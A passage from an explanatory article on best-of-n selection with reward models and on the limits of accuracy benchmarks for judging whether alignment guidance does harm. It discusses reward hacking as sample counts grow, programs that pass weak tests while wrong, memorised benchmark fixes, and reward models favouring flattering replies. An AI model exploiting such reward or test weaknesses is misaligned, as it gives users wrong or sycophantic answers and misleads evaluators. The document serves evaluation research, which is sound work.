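3. Draw up to n fresh responses, one at a time, and accept each with a probability proportional to its weight.
4. Return the first one accepted. If none is accepted, return one further draw.

Best-of-n can make a response up to n times as likely as it is under the base model. Here the limit depends on β and the highest possible reward, so it stops growing as n increases.

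The four pencil answers from the first section show the effect. Suppose the base model produces only those four, equally often. As n grows, best-of-n returns the polished wrong answer, 35, almost every time. InferenceTimePessimism with β = 1 returns the correct answer 38% of the time once n is large, compared with 25% for the base model. But this share depends heavily on β. It is 29% at β = 4, 40% at 0.7, 19% at 0.2 and zero at 0.1.

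On GSM8K with the OASST reward model, best-of-n lost accuracy at large n, while InferenceTimePessimism stayed accurate and its proxy reward stopped rising. The theory guarantees a minimum level of performance for each β, so accuracy may still fall if it starts above that level. Huang and colleagues find that good results depend on tuning β, whose ideal value depends on the reward error and the base model's coverage. Steady accuracy also isn't necessarily higher accuracy, since Sriraman and Block pointed out that well-tuned best-of-n mostly matched or beat the algorithm in these experiments.

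Best-of-Tails, which Hsu, Lei and Chen introduced in 2026, adjusts the penalty to the reward scores. As Gui and colleagues describe it, the method estimates how slowly the upper tail of the scores thins out, and uses the estimate to choose between bold and cautious selection within the Tsallis family of divergences, which includes both KL and chi-squared. It needs no marked answers, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell whether the responses in the tail are correct. Yano and colleagues argue that best-of-n can keep improving under heavy-tailed scores if correct answers dominate the tail, in which case caution would be unnecessary. Gui and colleagues couldn't run a controlled comparison with Best-of-Tails or InferenceTimePessimism because the PPE data lack some quantities that these methods require.

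### Penalising unfamiliar responses

Yu and colleagues change the score instead of the selection rule. They subtract the caution penalty described in the previous section, which is large for unfamiliar responses. Training the network behind it takes only prompts and ordinary responses from the base model, with no marks. Accuracy at n = 512 was:

| Task | Reward alone | Reward and penalty | Penalty alone |
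|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, combining the reward with the penalty scored 9.6 points higher than the reward alone but only 0.8 points higher than the penalty alone, so nearly all of the gain came from the penalty. On the other two tasks, the combination did worse than the penalty alone. As the previous section explained, part of these gains may come from answers being in the required format, and a developer could get that part more easily with a better parser.

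More complex networks predicted the reward model's features about twice as accurately as simpler ones but gave lower accuracy on GSM8K at large n (78.4–80.2% compared with 81.3–82.2%). Yu and colleagues explain that a very good predictor also does well on unfamiliar responses, so its error no longer distinguishes them from familiar ones. Predicting the features of a randomly initialised network, a standard technique for detecting novelty, gave at most 74.9%.

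### Stopping early

Yano and colleagues try to find the turning point while the responses are still being generated. After each new response, their rule fits two overlapping bell curves to the scores for that prompt. It treats the curve with the higher mean as the correct answers and the other as the wrong ones. If the supposed wrong answers have the wider spread, the earlier formula for n* estimates how many responses it will take for their highest score to catch up with that of the correct answers. Sampling stops once there are at least n* responses and at least 32, and the method returns the highest-scoring one.

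The reported results are for RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, the reward model with which hacking was particularly common. On the datasets where hacking occurred, the stopping rule was more accurate than ordinary best-of-n and used far fewer samples. Where accuracy rose steadily, stopping early did not improve it. A developer needs an answer key to know which case applies.

The estimate of n* is also sensitive to small errors in the standard deviations. If the two means are one point apart, reducing the difference between the standard deviations from 0.4 to 0.3 raises n* from 23 to 259. With 32 scores split evenly between the two curves, each standard deviation is uncertain by about 18%, even if the rule assigns every score correctly. The minimum of 32 also makes the rule useless for the six bad PPE pairings, where the best n was 1 or 2. In four of those pairings, wrong programs outranked correct ones more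 often than not, so the rule could also mistake one group for the other. Yano and colleagues include a safeguard against this and acknowledge that such cases need more work.

### Requiring other samples to agree

*Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) combines the reward with a vote. It extracts the final answer from each of n responses, groups equivalent answers, and discards every answer whose share of the responses is below a threshold α. It then returns the remaining answer with the highest reward. In the experiments, an answer's reward is the average reward of all responses that reach it.

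In the pencil example, suppose the slip that leads to 35 occurs in 0.2% of responses, or about four times in 2,000. With α = 0.5%, an answer must appear more than ten times to be kept, so 35 is dropped even if it looks polished. If the base model made the same slip 5% of the time, 35 would pass the cutoff and could still be selected.

Di and colleagues tested Best-of-Majority with AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, on GSM8K, MATH-500 and the harder competition problems of AIME24. On AIME24 with Qwen3-4B, best-of-n accuracy tended to fall as n rose from 100 to 2,000. Best-of-Majority's accuracy stayed roughly steady, and it beat both best-of-n and a plain majority vote from n = 200 upwards. On GSM8K with a smaller base model, it only matched best-of-n.

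The threshold can reject correct answers that the base model rarely produces. An answer that appears once in a thousand responses can't pass α = 0.5% except by luck, yet drawing thousands of responses is most worthwhile on problems where the right answer is that rare. The method also needs answers that a program can group, so it can't be used for most chat and is difficult to apply to free-form code.

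### The setting that remains

None of the last three methods needs marked answers while it runs, and neither does InferenceTimePessimism. But each leaves a setting whose best value depends on something that marked answers would help to measure:

| Method | Setting | What the best value depends on | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| InferenceTimePessimism | β | Reward error and the base model's coverage | Up to twice as many responses |
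| Caution | Weight of the penalty | How reliable the reward model is on the task | One trained network and two more passes per response |
| Early stopping | Smallest number of samples | How closely the scores follow two bell curves | Very little, and it can save samples |
| Best-of-Majority | α | How often the base model gives the correct answer | Hundreds of samples, and code to group answers |

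The weight given to the penalty in Caution can affect accuracy considerably. Yu and colleagues varied it on GSM8K from 0 (reward only) to 1 (penalty only). At n = 512, accuracy was 71.2% at a weight of 0, 76.0% at 0.4, 81.0% at 0.8 and 79.8% at 1. Any weight from 0.6 upwards worked well in this test, so a rough search would have been enough. Without marked answers, though, a developer would have had no direct way to tell that 0.8 was more accurate than 0.4.

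### Moving a setting to another task

A good setting for one task can be a bad one for another, even when both tasks have answer keys. In the results for caution, a mix of reward and penalty was best on GSM8K, while the penalty alone was best on BIG-Bench Hard. Changing the base model can matter as much. The pooled PPE results would cap Eurus-RM-7B at n = 2 on programming problems. That cap suits programs by Claude 3 Haiku, where the reward model's top choices were worse than average, but it probably gives up much of the gain on programs by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where they were much better than average.

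Chat is even less like the tasks these benchmarks measure. Results on a coding benchmark would limit a reward model that judges tone well but code badly to n = 1, and a chat service that adopted this cap would lose the better tone. Conversely, a reward model that ranks mathematics answers well would pass at n = 256, but it might favour the most flattering reply to a worried patient, and mathematics scores would not reveal this.

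Using accuracy measurements to set n is therefore safest when a service's questions resemble ones with known answers. A homework tutor, for example, can choose n using past exam questions and their answer keys, then apply it to students' new questions, which have no key. Even then, the same n has to serve both easy and hard questions, and Huang and colleagues note that the turning point for an individual prompt may be impossible to know in practice.

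For mixed uses, accuracy seems to work better as a limit than as the goal. A developer could choose the strength with the best preference score among those that pass a non-inferiority test on mathematics and code. This protects the capabilities that the tests cover. The developer could also use different strengths for different kinds of request, if the service can reliably distinguish them.

### Keeping some questions untouched

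Once a developer has used accuracy to choose a setting, the same accuracy figure is no longer an independent check on it. The winner's curse applies to choosing settings as it does to choosing responses. With 500 questions and 10% of the answers changed, the standard error of a difference in accuracy is 1.4 points. If the developer tries ten settings that are all as good as the baseline, the highest-scoring one will appear up to about 2 points better on average.

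Testing on a second set of questions, which the developer doesn't look at while tuning, removes this error. Gui and colleagues' two halves are enough for a single choice of n. But if the developer sees a poor result on the second half, changes the method and tests it there again, the second half has become part of the tuning. Developers are more likely to repeat this cycle when a method has several settings.

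Testing on new questions from the same benchmark only helps detect settings that scored well by chance. If the parser misses correct answers that lack a final answer line, tuning will favour settings that produce the line, and the second half of the benchmark will also show a gain because the same parser marks it. Nor will the second half reveal a problem if the base model saw the whole benchmark in training. The final check should therefore include a different benchmark with a different marking rule.

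Guidance strength can also be tuned on a measure other than accuracy. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that an LLM judge or a larger reward model could serve as the true reward for HedgeTune. The chosen setting would reflect the judge's biases, but accuracy could still be used to test it independently.

### When answers can be marked at run time

For some tasks, the marking rule is available when the user asks the question. A proof checker can verify a formal proof, and a user may supply unit tests with a request for code. The reward model then isn't needed to find a correct answer. If the base model is right 10% of the time, a set of 32 responses will include at least one correct answer 97% of the time. A reliable marker will find it, but a reward model may not.

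Yano and colleagues compared a perfect marker with reward models on a collection with 10,000 responses to each problem. Accuracy rose quickly with n under the perfect marker, but under reward models it often rose more slowly, levelled off or fell. The gap often widened as n grew.

The reward model can still rank the responses that pass the tests. Its bias toward clear or well-presented code does much less harm there, because every candidate has already passed. But the tests may be incomplete, and a large n raises the chance of sampling a program that passes them and still fails on other inputs.

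## What does accuracy on checkable tasks miss?

Suppose a developer turns the guidance on, repeats the mathematics and coding benchmarks, and finds that accuracy hasn't moved. It is tempting to conclude that alignment did no harm, but that conclusion needs five assumptions:

1. The marking rule tells right answers from wrong ones.
2. A response with the right answer reached it by sound reasoning.
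3. The benchmark would have registered a loss.
4. Tasks without an answer key respond to guidance as the benchmark tasks do.
5. Guidance can do harm only by making answers wrong.

A better benchmark can make the assumptions about marking, reasoning and difficulty safer, but no answer key can establish the assumptions about other tasks and other harms.

### Wrong programs that pass

Unit tests check a program on a limited set of inputs, so a wrong program can pass. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied this on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. They took programs that passed the original tests and ran them on the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+. The weaker the model, the more of its passing programs failed the larger suite. One such program was supposed to pick the positive numbers out of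 a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so they couldn't catch the mistake.

The paper is mainly about resampling, in which a model keeps writing programs until one passes. Its figures for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval show why this favours false passes. For this model, 58% of the tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of a correct program at each attempt. On the other 42% the chance is 13%. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. This gives:

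| Attempts allowed | Tasks with a passing program | Correct | Passing but wrong | Wrong share of the passes at the last attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.9% | 55.9% | 11.0% | 16% |
| 2 | 81.6% | 64.4% | 17.2% | 42% |
| 3 | 88.3% | 67.2% | 21.1% | 58% |
| No limit | 100% | 71.6% | 28.4% | approaches 63% |

The chances on any one task never change, but hard tasks make up 83% of those remaining after one failed attempt and 97% after two. On a hard task, the next program is a false pass 22% of the time and correct only 13% of the time. If a false pass does as much harm as a correct program does good, the best limit here is two attempts. When Stroebl and colleagues counted the harm of a false pass as four times the benefit of a correct program, the best limit fell to five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared.

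In an accuracy check, the reward model selects the programs and the tests only mark them. If the tests accept a fixed 25% of wrong programs, a true accuracy loss of 4 points appears as a loss of 3. But the loss can disappear entirely if selection changes the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. Suppose true accuracy falls from 70% to 66% while that share rises from 20% to 30%. Measured accuracy then goes from 76% to 76.2%. Such a change is plausible because a reward model that favors polished, nearly correct programs selects the kind of mistake that a small test suite misses. Marking the selected programs with a larger suite than the one used for tuning guards against this.

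### Correct programs that fail

Tests can also be too strict. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks that require a model to fix reported problems in real software projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for behaviour that the task description left out. One test file imported a function by a name that wasn't in the description, so a working fix that used a different name failed. The audit left out tasks that o3 solved consistently, and the faulty tasks it found make up about 16% of the full benchmark.

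OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated pipeline with human supervision flagged 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, while human engineers flagged 249. The counts differed most for tests that let incomplete fixes pass, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the pipeline in 4.1%.

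The best models were passing 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro. By the lower count, 27.4% of its tasks are broken, so a model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 7.7% of the benchmark. It may have guessed an unstated requirement, remembered the original fix, or written an incomplete fix that the tests didn't catch. When checking guidance, strict tests cause the most trouble if the reward changes how a model organises its code, because the score can then rise or fall with no change in how many programs work.

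### Right answers from wrong steps

The answer key for a mathematics problem usually contains only the final answer, so a solution with two errors that cancel out earns full marks. In *ProcessBench* (2024), annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% of the solutions with correct final answers on the easiest of four problem sets and in 18.8% on the next. The share was 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, the hardest set, which consists of olympiad-level problems.

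Guidance could make a model's written reasoning worse without affecting measured accuracy. If accuracy stays at 70% while the share of correct answers with a faulty step rises from 10% to 20%, the share of questions answered correctly with no faulty steps falls from 63% to 56%.

In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people read solutions chosen by best-of-n, by a reward-weighted vote and by two search methods that score each step. The readers rejected a correct answer if its solution skipped essential steps, misused a theorem, miscalculated or misunderstood the problem. As the number of samples grew, accuracy generally rose whether judged by the answer key or by the readers, but the gap between the two measures remained. Selection therefore didn't repair the reasoning, but it didn't seem to damage it.

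That is fairly reassuring for rewards from models built for mathematics, like those in the experiment. A preference reward that favours confident explanations might behave differently. The error rate also depends on what counts as an error. Wang and colleagues found more false positives from Llama-3.1-70B than from a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, partly because the Llama model skipped more steps. Skipped steps make a solution hard to trust, but they don't prove that the reasoning was wrong.

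An evaluator can read a sample of solutions with correct answers, some generated with guidance and some without. With 100 of each and an error rate near 20%, the margin of error on the difference is about 11 percentage points, so the comparison detects only large changes. An LLM judge could read many more solutions, but GPT-4o did poorly at finding these errors in the same study, and a developer should compare any newer judge with human readers before relying on it.

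The problem is worse on multiple-choice questions, because a model can guess the right letter without reasoning. Frick and colleagues dropped most prompts that the base model answered correctly less than 10% of the time, partly to avoid rewarding correct letters that followed nonsensical reasoning.

### Questions the model can still get wrong

Best-of-n can lower accuracy only on questions that the base model sometimes gets wrong. Let p be the chance that a response is correct, and let A be the chance that the reward model ranks a correct response above a wrong one. With two draws, the ranking matters only when one is right and the other wrong, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). Selection then succeeds with probability A instead of one half, so moving from one draw to best-of-2 changes accuracy by

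p(1 − p)(2A − 1)

The table applies this to a poor reward model with A = 0.4, on benchmarks where every question is equally hard. The last column gives roughly how many questions are needed for an 80% chance of detecting the loss at the 5% significance level, if both methods answer the same questions with separate samples.

| Base model's accuracy | Change in accuracy, in points | Questions needed |
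|---|---|---|
| 50% | −5.0 | 1,600 |
| 80% | −3.2 | 2,500 |
| 90% | −1.8 | 4,400 |
| 98% | −0.4 | 20,000 |

A bad reward model that is easy to detect when the base model's accuracy is 50% is almost undetectable when that accuracy is 98%. Current models score close to 98% on GSM8K, which makes it a weak test for them, though it might still be hard enough for a smaller or older model.

To choose a benchmark, a developer can draw perhaps 16 responses per question from the base model and count the questions with both right and wrong answers, since selection can matter only on those. The developer needs to repeat the count for each new base model because benchmarks become outdated quickly. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro, for example, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

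Tests at large n should still include some easy questions, because best-of-n can then find even rare wrong answers. The PPE data mostly exclude prompts with more than 90% correct responses. This makes the remaining prompts more informative about ordinary ranking, but it also removes some prompts where a rare wrong answer with a high reward score could lower accuracy a lot.

Contamination, where the base model has seen the benchmark during training, can also hide harm. If the base model has memorised an answer, it will give that answer in almost every sample, so the reward model has little chance to lower accuracy. The same reward model might lower accuracy considerably on problems the base model hasn't seen.

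OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or exact task details for some SWE-bench Verified problems. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning included a parameter that the hidden tests required but the task didn't clearly call for, and the software version that introduced it. A developer can check for memorisation by measuring the effect of guidance separately on public problems and on private or newly written ones. If accuracy falls only on the private or new problems, memorisation is a likely reason.

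### From one checkable task to the rest

Good results in mathematics don't guarantee good results even in code, the only domain where trained reward models had negative tails on the PPE pools. To see whether such measures predict what people prefer, Frick and colleagues used each of nine reward models to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each reward model scored the same 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and the researchers turned its scores into preference pairs for training with direct preference optimization (DPO). Chatbot Arena users then cast 12,190 votes in blind comparisons of the resulting models.

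| Reward model | Correct answer ranked higher, mathematics | Correct program ranked higher, MBPP+ | Arena score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 79% | 68% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 71% | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 73% | 44% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B | 68% | 74% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 71% | 54% | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 52% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 63% | 59% | 1173 |
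| InternLM2-20B | 70% | 58% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 65% | 49% | 1172 |

The untrained model scored 1178. The correlation between the Arena score and ranking accuracy in this table is 0.75 for mathematics and 0.41 for code. These figures are very uncertain because they come from nine reward models, and a 95% interval for the 0.75 is about 0.2 to 0.95. InternLM2-7B ranked wrong programs above correct ones more often than not, yet training with it produced the third most popular model. Users either asked for little code or didn't notice the mistakes.

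Human-preference accuracy, measured on pairs labeled by people, predicted the votes better than the correctness measures did. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers judged each reward model by its weaker prompt categories instead of its average, which suggests that good performance in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another. When they adjusted the votes for style, human-preference accuracy predicted them slightly less well, while the correctness measures predicted them as well as before. Checking against answer keys may therefore measure a part of quality that doesn't depend on presentation. But these results concern training, and a reward model may have different effects when it selects among finished responses.

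Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence on best-of-n in *RewardBench 2*. They tested 113 reward models on finding the one correct response among four, mostly for prompts that earlier benchmarks had not used. They then used each model to pick the best of 16 responses on seven other tasks. Average benchmark scores and average best-of-16 scores correlated at 0.87. Scores on the benchmark's mathematics questions predicted best-of-n results well on both mathematics and code. Liu and colleagues also found that reward models with higher RM-Bench scores produced larger best-of-n gains on code and mathematics.

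This supports some transfer between checkable tasks, but less than the correlation of 0.87 might suggest. The 113 models' scores varied widely, which makes a high correlation more likely than it would be among a few good candidates. The correlations were also lower for IFEval and for PopQA, a set of factual questions. Only one of the seven tasks, AlpacaEval 2, involved open-ended chat, and an LLM judge scored it. A trend across reward models also may not hold for a particular one, as InternLM2-7B shows.

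The link was also much weaker after training. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models in reinforcement learning and found that every reasonably good one led to about the same result. Some top-scoring reward models did badly when they were built from a different starting model than the one being trained. A reward-model benchmark can therefore be useful for one application and misleading for another.

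### Harm that leaves the answers right

Most accuracy benchmarks consist of neutral questions. They contain no harmful requests, so a decoder that has stopped refusing them would score the same as before. They also contain no opinions to agree with, so they are unlikely to reveal a reward that favours flattery. Scoring ignores tone, so measured accuracy can rise while general answers get worse, as with TARo and the Qwen model.

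The *RewardBench 2* scores suggest that judging mathematics and judging safety are different skills. Of the 21 top models that Malik and colleagues list, Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, scores highest on mathematics (89.8%) and lowest on safety (88.1%). The model with the highest safety score (96.9%) scores 67.2% on mathematics. Listing only models with high averages exaggerates such contrasts, because it excludes models that are poor at both. All 21 safety scores are also fairly high. Even so, an evaluator who wants to know about safety should measure it directly.

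Accuracy can also miss a loss of variety. A model asked to name a colour of the rainbow has seven correct answers. If the reward model scores "red" slightly higher than the others, best-of-n with a large n will answer "red" almost every time and remain perfectly accurate. *RewardBench 2* includes such questions and checks whether the score gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among correct ones.

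Evaluators can turn some of these harms into checkable tasks. To test for sycophancy, they can add a user's wrong suggestion to a mathematics problem ("I think it's 31") and compare how much accuracy falls with and without guidance. This covers only sycophancy about facts, not praise for a bad poem, which can't be checked against an answer key.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argue more broadly that two services can run the same model and behave differently, which a test of the model alone can't detect. For example, one service might answer a question about a drug interaction immediately, while the other first asks about the patient's medications and allergies. The researchers also audited 16 benchmarks and found none that scored whether a response helps users check it for themselves.

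Their position paper's answer of "none" depends on a strict rubric they designed, although two outside coders applied it with high agreement. The paper also reports a small experiment with three models, four sets of instructions and 180 transcripts. The same instruction to support checking raised one model's score to the maximum and left another's unchanged. If the effect of instructions can depend this much on the model, the effect of guidance may depend on both the model and the instructions, so the final test should use the prompts and tools of the real service.

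### Why run a test that proves so little?

Failing an accuracy test can be strong evidence of harm even when passing it is weak evidence of safety. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that guidance does serious harm of some kind. If it does, the test has a 50% chance of detecting it, since much of the possible harm wouldn't affect accuracy. If it doesn't, the test raises a false alarm 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a failed test raises the chance of harm from 30% to 81%, while a passed one lowers it to 18%. (The numbers are invented.)

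An 18% chance of serious harm is too high to justify a claim that alignment did no harm. But the test is inexpensive, since one marked pool can be reused for many checks of best-of-n, and a failure could spare the developer a much more expensive study with human evaluators. The test is useful only if harmful guidance has a real chance of failing it. On a saturated benchmark, guidance might fail 5% of the time whether or not it does harm, and a pass would then leave the developer's 30% estimate of serious harm unchanged.
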